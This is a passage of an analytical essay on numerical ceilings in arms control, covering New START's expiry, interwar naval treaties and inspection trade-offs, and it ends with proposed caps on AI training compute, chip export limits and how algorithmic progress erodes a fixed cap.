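The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) also lists doing nothing and revising the agreement as possible responses. The parties to the CFE Treaty chose to revise it in 1996.

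Sanctions usually need support from other countries, which may not feel threatened. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed only a limited political interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. Other governments may also doubt the evidence. Many American allies distrusted US claims after Washington failed to convince them in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. They may also have found it easier to dispute the evidence than to respond.

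### The end of New START

New START broke down over inspections and data before anyone accused Russia of having too many warheads. Both countries had met its limits by the 5 February 2018 deadline. They agreed to halt inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. That November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. In January 2023 the US State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections and failing to hold the commission meeting.

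The next month, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that he said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia stopped sharing data on its forces but said it would still respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

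The United States responded with matching steps, denying Russia information that Russia was already denying it. It withheld its half-yearly data in March 2023. In June it stopped sending notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers, withheld flight-test data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It said it would reverse these measures if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did not.

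The State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. It also had high confidence that Russia had not gone above the limits on a large scale. This was a possible breach of the ceiling under a strict standard, but too small to matter under Nitze's. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the finding relied on national technical means, since inspectors had not been to Russia for years.

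The federation's estimates of how many warheads each side could add show why a small excess would have made little military difference.

| Force | United States could add | Russia could add |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

The American bombers could be ready within days or weeks, though keeping live nuclear weapons aboard would raise the risk of accidents and terrorist attacks. The submarines would take many months, because each one has to return to port. Fully loading their missiles could add 800 to 900 warheads, but commanders could then no longer fire a missile carrying only a few. The land-based missiles would need considerable time and staff. The United States could therefore have responded fairly quickly to a Russian excess of a few dozen warheads, but a Russian decision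 to load hundreds would have been far more serious.

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

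Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, describes what followed. Axios reported on the day New START expired that American and Russian representatives in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Trump called for a new, better treaty. His under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said it should cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament negotiations at that stage.

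On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country was still observing the limits and would continue only as long as the United States did. The United States made no matching promise. DiNanno pointed out that it had nuclear capacity in reserve that it could use if the president ordered it. Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen launch tubes that the navy had closed on submarines to comply with New START, and work was allowed to start in March 2026.

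Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiations on New START, warned senators that if the United States began to expand its deployed force, Russia could add warheads faster. That gives the United States a reason to stay near the old limits even without a treaty. But neither side can now count the warheads inside the other's missiles, so either might add warheads in the mistaken belief that the other already has.

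## What ceilings do to budgets, force planning and security

Adding warheads now that New START has expired would cost the United States and Russia money. Supporters of the treaty used this argument in 2020, as it neared its original expiry date. Inside Defense's *Dems call on Trump to extend New START Treaty* quotes lawmakers who called a five-year extension "clearly the right financial and national security choice". The hope of saving money is much older. The preamble of the Washington Naval Treaty, in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" among its aims.

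A ceiling saves the difference between what a state would have spent without it and what the state actually spends. Budgets show only actual spending, so any claim about savings depends on an estimate of what the state would have spent without the ceiling.

### Naval spending after 1922

The US Navy spent about $650 million in the fiscal year ending in June 1921, a few months before the Washington conference. Its estimates for 1924 were $322 million, about half as much, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates.

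But the treaty limited only warships, and American defence spending as a whole fell even faster. Historical Statistics of the United States puts it at $2,581 million in 1921, $929 million in 1922 and $680 million in 1923, a drop of almost three quarters in two years. Most of the drop came from cutting back after the First World War.

Britain's figures, from Hansard (1925), show even less sign of a saving. The last two rows are estimates.

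| Year | Navy (£ million) | Army (£ million) | Air force (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–23 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 14.6 |
| 1923–24 | 59.2 | 55.5 | 16.6 |
| 1924–25 | 60.7 | 54.5 | 19.1 |
| 1925–26 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 21.3 |

Over these years the army, which had no treaty ceiling, cut its spending by 18 per cent, while the navy cut its own by 2 per cent.

The table starts just after the treaty, so it misses the largest cuts. Britain's total defence spending had already fallen from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million in 1921–22. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* says that output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921 and that even newspapers that usually supported the navy wanted deep cuts. In May 1921, six months before the conference opened, the Treasury told departments to cut their ordinary spending from £603 million to £490 million.

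The better argument for the treaty is that it prevented a later rise in spending. In March 1921 a member of parliament asked how many capital ships incorporating the lessons of the war each navy would have by 1925 if building went ahead as planned. The answer was one for Britain, 11 for Japan and 18 for the United States (Hansard, 1921). British leaders feared that keeping up would mean "overwhelming expenditure".

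To match Japan, Britain would have needed ten more ships. The treaty let it build two, which cost about £7.5 million each. By a rough calculation, the other eight would have cost £60 million at that price, or £12 million a year over five years, almost a fifth of the naval budget for 1925–26. Matching the Americans would have cost about twice as much.

This may overstate the saving, because the other two navies might not have finished their ships even without the treaty. Many members of Congress wanted to cut the American programme, and Japan was already stretched. Even after the treaty, Japan's navy took about 15 per cent of national spending, against 7 per cent in Britain (Hansard, 1925). The treaty probably explains little of the fall in spending around 1922, but it helped all three governments keep battleship spending down afterwards. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) similarly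 find in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the naval treaties held back spending on large warships for over a decade while other kinds of arming continued.

### What larger nuclear forces would cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) gives an indication of what the United States might have spent without New START's ceiling. It estimates the cost, in 2020 dollars, of returning to the limits of three earlier treaties, one of which, START II, never took effect.

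| Deployed warheads | How the Pentagon would get there | One-time cost | Extra cost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 to 2,200 | Keep to existing plans | $0 | $0 |
| 3,000 to 3,500 | Put more warheads on planned missiles | $0.1 billion | $0 |
| 6,000 | Put more warheads on each missile and buy some new missiles, submarines or bombers | $88–149 billion | $4–10 billion |
| 3,000 | Keep today's loads and buy more missiles, submarines or bombers | $114–172 billion | $3–8 billion |
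| 6,000 | Buy as many missiles, submarines and bombers as START I allowed | $410–439 billion | $24–28 billion |

Existing plans already met the lowest level because the estimate counts the weapons available for bombers, whereas New START counted each bomber as one warhead.

The method of expanding a nuclear arsenal matters more than the number of warheads. The Pentagon could reach about 3,000 warheads for $100 million or for $172 billion, depending on the method. The cheaper method uses warheads and missiles that the United States already has or plans to buy. It puts more warheads on each missile, so an attacker who destroys one missile destroys more of the force. Spreading the same warheads over more missiles avoids this, but the additional missiles probably couldn't arrive before the late 2030s or early 2040s.

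These estimates leave out the Department of Energy's cost of making and maintaining extra warheads, which could be considerable for anything beyond a modest increase. They also leave out the cost of new bases, training facilities and factories.

The lawmakers' claim was therefore plausible but not proven. If the United States would have kept its forces the same after the treaty expired, extending the treaty saved nothing on forces. If there was a one-in-ten chance that expiry would lead to the $172 billion expansion, the expected saving was about $17 billion.

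Congress has so far approved little spending specifically for exceeding New START's limits, mainly the $62 million for submarine launch tubes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* also gives a much larger figure, about $1 trillion over the next decade for nuclear programmes. Most of that pays for replacements that the government planned while New START was in force, so the total is not the cost of losing the treaty.

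A ceiling can therefore coexist with very high spending, because old submarines and missiles still wear out and need replacing. The Congressional Budget Office's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* estimated that the plan at the time would cost $1.2 trillion over 30 years, although New START's limit of 1,550 warheads was in force.

### Cruisers after the battleship ceiling

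A government also saves less if it spends the money on something the ceiling doesn't cover. The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes, not their number.

Hansard lists ten cruisers in Japan's building programme for 1923–24 and 11 for 1924–25, though the two figures may include some of the same ships. The United States had six in the first year and two in the second, all left over from a programme that Congress approved in 1916. In 1924 Time printed figures showing that the US Navy would need 21 more cruisers, or 210,000 tons, to have the same 5:5:3 ratio in cruisers as in battleships. Congress authorised eight that December and 15 more in 1929.

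Some of this building would have happened anyway. Britain needed cruisers to protect its trade routes, and both Britain and the United States had built new ones before the conference. If the battleship race had continued, the navies would also have wanted cruisers to scout for their larger fleets.

The treaty had a clearer effect on the cruisers' size, because its upper limit became the standard for new ones. The limit was meant to keep cruisers from growing into small battleships. Its drafters set it at 10,000 tons partly because Britain wanted to keep a few cruisers that were already close to that weight. Most existing cruisers were much smaller, but after 1922 all five navies began building ships of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, since none wanted a cruiser weaker than a rival's.

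Even so, the substitution was only partial. The 21 cruisers in Time's figures would have weighed as much as six of the largest battleships the treaty allowed, and the United States had planned a far bigger battleship programme. The political damage was more serious. In a thesis on naval limitation, Hall (1982) dates the low point in relations between Britain and the United States to 1927, after the two failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva.

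In 1930 the London Naval Treaty closed much of the gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan responded by building up to its allowance in each class and investing in ship types the treaty left out. Surface ships of up to 600 tons were exempt, so Japanese designers tried to fit much of a destroyer's armament onto torpedo boats of that size. The boats were top-heavy, and one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing most of her crew.

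### Multiple warheads after SALT I

SALT I froze missile launchers in 1972, and over the next decade each superpower added thousands of warheads to its long-range forces. At least for the United States, this does not seem to have been the same kind of substitution, because it had first tested a missile with several independently aimed warheads in 1968 and begun deploying them in 1970, before the freeze.

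The American programme had other causes. The Pentagon wanted to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and hit more targets. The United States had also kept its force of land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 since 1967, although no treaty required it to. It was not trying to build more silos, so the freeze could hardly have led it to add warheads instead.

The freeze probably had more effect on the Soviet Union, which was still building silos when the talks began. Once it couldn't add silos, the main way to add land-based warheads was to put several on each missile. It began testing such missiles in 1973, but it had good reason to copy the American technology even without the freeze.

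The plans for multiple warheads may also have shaped the treaty. In 1970 each side proposed a ban on them that the other was likely to reject. The American version required inspections on Soviet territory, while the Soviet version allowed flight tests, which Moscow needed to catch up. A freeze on launchers let both programmes continue. It also stopped growth where the Soviet Union was ahead and left the United States free to use its lead in warheads.

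Such a choice is common in arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments pursue disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation, and uses the 1972 treaty on missile defences as its example. A government that wants an advantage may prefer a ceiling with a gap it is well placed to exploit, so the drafters may know exactly how the parties will get around the ceiling.

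### When a ceiling becomes a target

Suppose South has 420 missiles under a ceiling of 500. Its air force can ask for 80 more and point out that North is allowed 500. It can also warn that South may lose its unused allowance in the next treaty if negotiators start from what each side has. Before the ceiling, the air force had to explain why South needed any particular number, but now it can cite the one both governments signed.

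Navies used this argument between the wars. American figures from 1924 showed a shortage of cruisers relative to the 5:5:3 ratio, though the treaty applied no ratio to cruisers. In 1934 Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to the full limits of the naval treaties. Ukraine's supporters have used the proposed cap of 800,000 soldiers in much the same way.

A ceiling does not always have this effect. When New START's limits took effect in February 2018, the United States declared 1,350 deployed warheads, 200 below the ceiling. Russia declared 527 deployed missiles and bombers, against a limit of 700. It had fewer missiles but put more warheads on many of them, and it would have had to pay for another 173 missiles or bombers to reach the limit.

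A ceiling therefore probably encourages a buildup most when it is above what a country has and the legislature is willing to pay for more. Negotiators can reduce this risk by setting the ceiling below existing forces, which leaves no room to build up, but a lower ceiling makes cheating more valuable.

### Why hidden weapons matter more under a low ceiling

Fifty secret warheads are about 3 per cent of a ceiling of 1,550 and half of a ceiling of 100. The table shows what they could do in a surprise attack if each side deploys as many warheads as the ceiling allows, one per missile, and if, as in Schelling's example, each shot has an even chance of destroying a missile.

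| Ceiling | 50 hidden warheads as a share of the ceiling | Defender's missiles left if the attacker complied | Left if the attacker hid 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 3% | 775 | about 763 |
| 500 | 10% | 250 | about 238 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | about 38 |
| 50 | 100% | 25 | about 13 |

The hidden warheads destroy 12 or 13 more missiles in every row. That loss would matter little to the defender under a ceiling of 1,550, but under a ceiling of 50 it is half of the force the defender was counting on to retaliate.

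As ceilings fall, honest mistakes, such as errors in plutonium records, also matter more. Inspectors therefore have to look in more places and measure more exactly.

Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons change the balance of power most when nobody else has any. But a limit of zero is easier to check in one respect, because an inspector who finds a single weapon has proved a violation and doesn't have to count the rest.

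### Inspections that help an attacker

South could prove that it has no missiles in its mines by letting inspectors into every mine, factory and base. But the inspections would also show North where South keeps its legal missiles, and which ones North could destroy first. Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem is the main reason arms control is rare.

Coe and Vaynman begin with two rivals who disagree about something and can improve their bargaining position by arming. Arming is expensive, so both would be better off agreeing on the likely result and saving the money. In their account, the rivals fail to do so because inspectors sent to check for cheating also learn other things, and nobody can stop the inspecting side from using them. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but that doesn't explain why a state refuses inspectors who could make cheating visible.

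A deal therefore requires inspections that are good enough to deter South from cheating but do not reveal so much that North would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the first condition is:

λG − k ≤ [λ + τ(1 − λ)]S

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and k is the programme's cost. G is how much better off South would be with the new weapons than if North caught and punished it. τ is the chance that North detects a programme that has not yet succeeded, and S is the most the deal could be worth to South. The left side is South's expected gain from cheating, and the right side is its expected loss, because the deal ends if the programme succeeds and everyone sees the result, or if North finds it first.

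If S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 10 per cent, North needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detection. If South's engineers are twice as likely to succeed, North needs about 63 per cent.

Now suppose that inspections with more than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a programme would also show North how to destroy South's forces. In the first case, the two sides can agree on any chance of detection between 22 and 50 per cent, but in the second case no figure satisfies both.

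In Coe and Vaynman's model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting the weapon. North would see South's programme the moment it began and could respond as it would have without a deal. Both sides would save the cost of an arms race in the meantime. Only one side can arm in the paper's main model, but the results are similar in the online appendix, where both can.

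### The evidence and the replies

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors needed access to its sites. But it also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

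Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces because its stocks of war material were low. A British minister worried that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Other countries could, however, watch battleships being built without sending inspectors.

The talks on the INF Treaty show how negotiators can get around the problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept them at its own secret sites. The final treaty gave inspectors continuous access to one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was a banned type without learning the design of the others.

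The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other obstacles were present in each case, so that spending can't be attributed to the fear of inspections alone.

One such obstacle is that the rivals may not want a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks why adversaries negotiate before asking how they would verify an agreement. Russia's suspension of New START supports him. The treaty had managed the risks of inspections for years, but Moscow made its return conditional on a change in American support for Ukraine.

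Other scholars blame domestic politics, especially opposition from politicians who distrust the other side. Coe and Vaynman reply that these politicians object because the inspections on offer are too weak, and that stronger ones would be unsafe. This probably explains some opposition, but not that of critics who would reject any limit because they expect to win the arms race. The paper argues that even they should prefer a deal that gives them the same advantage more cheaply, but their rival would have to agree in advance to lose the race.

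There is also a dispute over whether any inspections could have shown that Iraq had no secret programme. Coe and Vaynman say a large enough team of inspectors could have, and point to the American team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. But that team worked under a military occupation, which no government would accept as part of a deal. Coe and Vaynman also cite British and French officials who thought the inspections of Germany in the 1920s had worked. Those inspectors did get most of Germany's heavy weapons destroyed, but they missed much of its secret training.

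The central point holds despite these objections. Iran now makes a similar argument about inspections at sites that the United States and Israel have bombed. Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticises governments that assume more openness is always safer, because openness during a gradual reduction could lead a state that feels exposed to build more weapons.

A trusted third party could inspect a site and report only whether the state was complying, but Iraq's experience shows why a state might doubt that the inspectors were independent. With better satellites, states wouldn't need to let anyone in. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for states to use national or commercial satellites to count missile launchers and track bombers, with each side's cooperation. This would be easier to accept than inspections, but satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile.

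### Planning around a rival's limit

A ceiling can help a military plan, even if it saves little money directly. Submarines and missiles stay in service for decades, so planners ordering them have to guess what an opponent will have decades later. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both the United States and Russia planned their new nuclear forces assuming that neither would exceed New START's limits.

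Without a limit, planners may buy more to be safe. Suppose inspections let North estimate that South has between 1,500 and 1,600 warheads. A cautious planner prepares for 1,600. If inspections end and the range widens to between 1,100 and 2,000, the planner prepares for 2,000, even though the midpoint hasn't changed. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military's top officers in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that less certain intelligence would lead commanders to "probably ask for more stuff".

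New START also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Without that ban, an analyst who sees a satellite stop working has more reason to suspect that an attack is coming.

A ceiling can also serve wider political aims. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared such challenges could lead to war. This approach worked best while there were only two superpowers. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, now favours adding a modest number of warheads because China's growing force gives the United States more targets to cover. If Russia and China each had 1,550 deployed warheads, the United States would face 3,100. Jane Vaynman, Coe's co-author, replies that Russia and China would probably respond to an American increase with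 their own, leaving the United States with the same problem and all three countries with larger arsenals.

### Ceilings that bind only one side

Critics doubt that a ceiling makes a hostile state predictable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls the idea a "chimera" because Russia and China want to overturn the international order the United States is trying to preserve. In its view, a rival will not limit the weapons it considers essential to that goal, so a treaty will either leave those weapons out or fail to limit them.

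A second paper from the National Institute for Public Policy adds that Washington wants to protect the negotiating process, so it hesitates to challenge violations and keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped complying. Members of the House Armed Services Committee said in 2023 that unenforceable agreements only undermine American security.

An open society is also easier to hold to its promises, because its legislature publishes budgets, its officials face lawsuits and its newspapers report leaks. A closed state can hide a programme more easily, so the same ceiling may restrict the open society more.

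The INF Treaty fits this description well. The United States went without land-based missiles of the banned ranges for years after finding that Russia was developing one. The treaty still allowed missiles on ships and aircraft, but Russia gained a weapon that the United States had given up.

New START fits it less well. Russia broke its duties on inspections and data, and spent money on weapons the treaty did not count. But American intelligence found no large excess over the limits, even after Russia suspended its participation. Russia may have complied with the limits because it had no need for more warheads, or because it knew the United States could quickly add hundreds of its own. If the second reason mattered, Russia's predictability depended partly on the United States keeping its own ability to exceed the ceiling.

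## Setting a ceiling on AI training compute

A ceiling on training compute would limit an activity, whereas most arms treaties limit a stock, such as 500 missiles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, proposes such a ceiling and compares it with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. That treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests. Similarly, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per model would not by itself limit the number of models. A developer could not train one model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it could train 50 models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each.

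### Thresholds that trigger duties

The compute thresholds in European and Californian law determine which developers must tell the government more about what they are doing, but they do not forbid anything.

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A developer that accepts the duties for models with systemic risk can still use ten or a hundred times as much compute.

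California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would cross only the European threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the state's 2025 law requires written governance frameworks and reports of safety incidents. Most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenues above $500 million.

Both laws need a rule for adding up compute, as a cap would. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ crosses the threshold with the second run. The EU also counts cumulative compute.

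The two laws differ in who can change the number. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold on its own to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. California's lawmakers considered letting the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature that recommends changes, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

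In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

Reporting thresholds and caps need updating in opposite directions. If regulators want reports only from the leading developers, they have to raise the threshold as ordinary models start to cross it. If a cap is meant to keep models below a dangerous level of ability, regulators have to lower it as developers learn to do more with the same compute.

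### Limits on chip sales

The United States has also set numerical limits on sales of AI chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. The rule capped how many chips each other country could buy.

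The rule measured allocations in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Each country could import 790 million units through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 units each. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the allocation, and companies that met security requirements could get more.

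A country with 50,000 H100s could still train large models. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, enough to pass a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours. The rule was meant to control where the AI industry grew, and it did not limit what anyone could train.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In December Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved customers in China if the US government got 25 per cent of the proceeds.

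The Commerce Department set conditions for these chip sales to China in January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the seller had to show that American buyers would not face shortages. For each product, the seller could ship China at most half as much computing power as it shipped to customers in the United States.

This last condition sets a ratio, like the 5:3 ratio between the American and Japanese navies, but no fixed total. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. The H200 is as fast at arithmetic as the H100, so 500,000 would be ten times what the 2025 rule allowed a typical country in the middle group. Because the limit rises with American purchases, it preserves an American lead in new chips of that type but doesn't slow either country down.

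### The proposed caps

Researchers and campaigners have proposed actual caps. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft treaty. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting both the total compute behind a model's output and the speed at which the model runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines controls on chips with tracking and law. The figures for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, come from *How to Catch a GPU*.

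| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence, monitoring or reporting above (FLOP) | Limit on speed or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | none |
| MIRI (2025) | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁵ | none | none |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |

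The figure of 10²⁵ is the least certain. *How to Catch a GPU* lists it as a strict limit, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as a number that regulatory proposals often cite as an initial ceiling, which would trigger more scrutiny. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly gives 10²¹ as the threshold in the 2023 treaty, but that is where regulation starts, and the ban starts at a level a thousand times higher.

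The highest caps in the table are a thousand times the lowest. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned many existing models. MIRI counted 50 to 100 models above that level by mid-2025. They include DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download both. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

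A cap of 10²⁷ was therefore about twice the compute of the largest models when Aguirre proposed it. If compute for leading models has kept doubling every six months, the largest runs would have reached 10²⁷ in early 2026 and about 3 × 10²⁷ by November. These figures are extrapolated because leading companies rarely publish their training compute. If they are roughly right, even the loosest caps in the table would now limit the largest runs.

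### Why MIRI chose 10²⁴

MIRI would rather limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late. A limit on training compute avoids this problem because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and inspectors can check the estimate by monitoring the chips.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the institute's choice of number. It starts from the fact that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's errors in guessing the next piece of text will fall as compute rises, but a lower error rate does not translate directly into an ability to design a weapon or do AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both have been improving quickly.

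MIRI therefore wanted a ceiling well below the compute used to train the leading models. It did not consider those models dangerous enough to ban, but thought they might be close to that point. It also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used.

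A higher cap would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000. MIRI gave this less weight than the risk of setting the cap too high. It set the lower threshold, where monitoring begins, at 10²² FLOP, partly to avoid monitoring hobbyists. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week at full speed to reach that threshold.

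These reasons support a cap below the training compute of the leading models, but they would support 3 × 10²³ or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP almost as well as 10²⁴. The round number is a convenient place to stop, like the equal shares and round figures that Schelling described. MIRI calls its thresholds a best guess and says that adopting them would mean gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with existing methods.

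### How a fixed cap erodes

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what would take 10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP today. The table shows the effect of three years of progress at three rates.

| Yearly gain | What 10²⁴ FLOP buys, in today's terms | Cap that would keep ability the same | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10²⁴ |
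|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |
| 16 times | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 hours |

The last column is based on MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which assumes that the chips run at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would take two and a half times as long.

After three years at the slowest rate, the cap would allow models somewhat above GPT-4's level, measured by compute. At the fastest rate, it would allow models above the level of any model with a public compute estimate. To keep ability the same at either of the two faster rates, the cap would have to be below 10²², so the treaty would have to ban runs that it originally didn't monitor.

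Money would also stop being an obstacle. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about a million dollars when MIRI wrote. If efficiency tripled each year, the same result would cost about $37,000 after three years. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of the same computing performance fell by about 30 per cent a year, which would reduce the total further, to about $13,000.

The rates are in dispute. The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a wide range of five to 14 months. Over three years, halving every five months gives a gain of almost 150 times, while halving every 14 months gives a gain of six times. Aguirre cites a rate of 2.5 times a year for image recognition. MIRI thinks more recent data show a much faster trend than threefold, though the analysis it pointed to was still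 unpublished. The sixfold and sixteenfold rows show the effect if MIRI is right.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. One measure is how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same error on the same text. Another is how much less a latecomer needs to match a model that a leader released a year earlier. The second reduction will usually be larger, because the latecomer can use better data and train on the outputs of the leader's model.

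Past rates of algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to progress under a cap. A cap would slow progress because developers have found many improvements by running large experiments, and they would have no new, larger models to copy from. But a company that can't buy more compute has a stronger reason to spend its money on better algorithms.

Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Negotiators who planned to lower the cap by two-thirds each year would have had no time to react to such a jump.

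Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development, even one set below what developers commonly use. MIRI would also restrict research on better algorithms. Inspectors would let monitored runs use only methods on an approved list, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. But a research ban is much harder to define than a numerical limit, and adding one would lose some of the simplicity that makes a ceiling attractive.

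The alternative is to keep lowering the cap. Miotti's treaty would require a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that could adjust the cap when a model reached a given score on broad tests of ability with less compute than the previous best.

Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would each have a veto. If either vetoed the change, the old threshold would return and continue to become less effective over time, so a government that wanted a looser cap could get one by refusing to lower it.

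### What a cap on training leaves out

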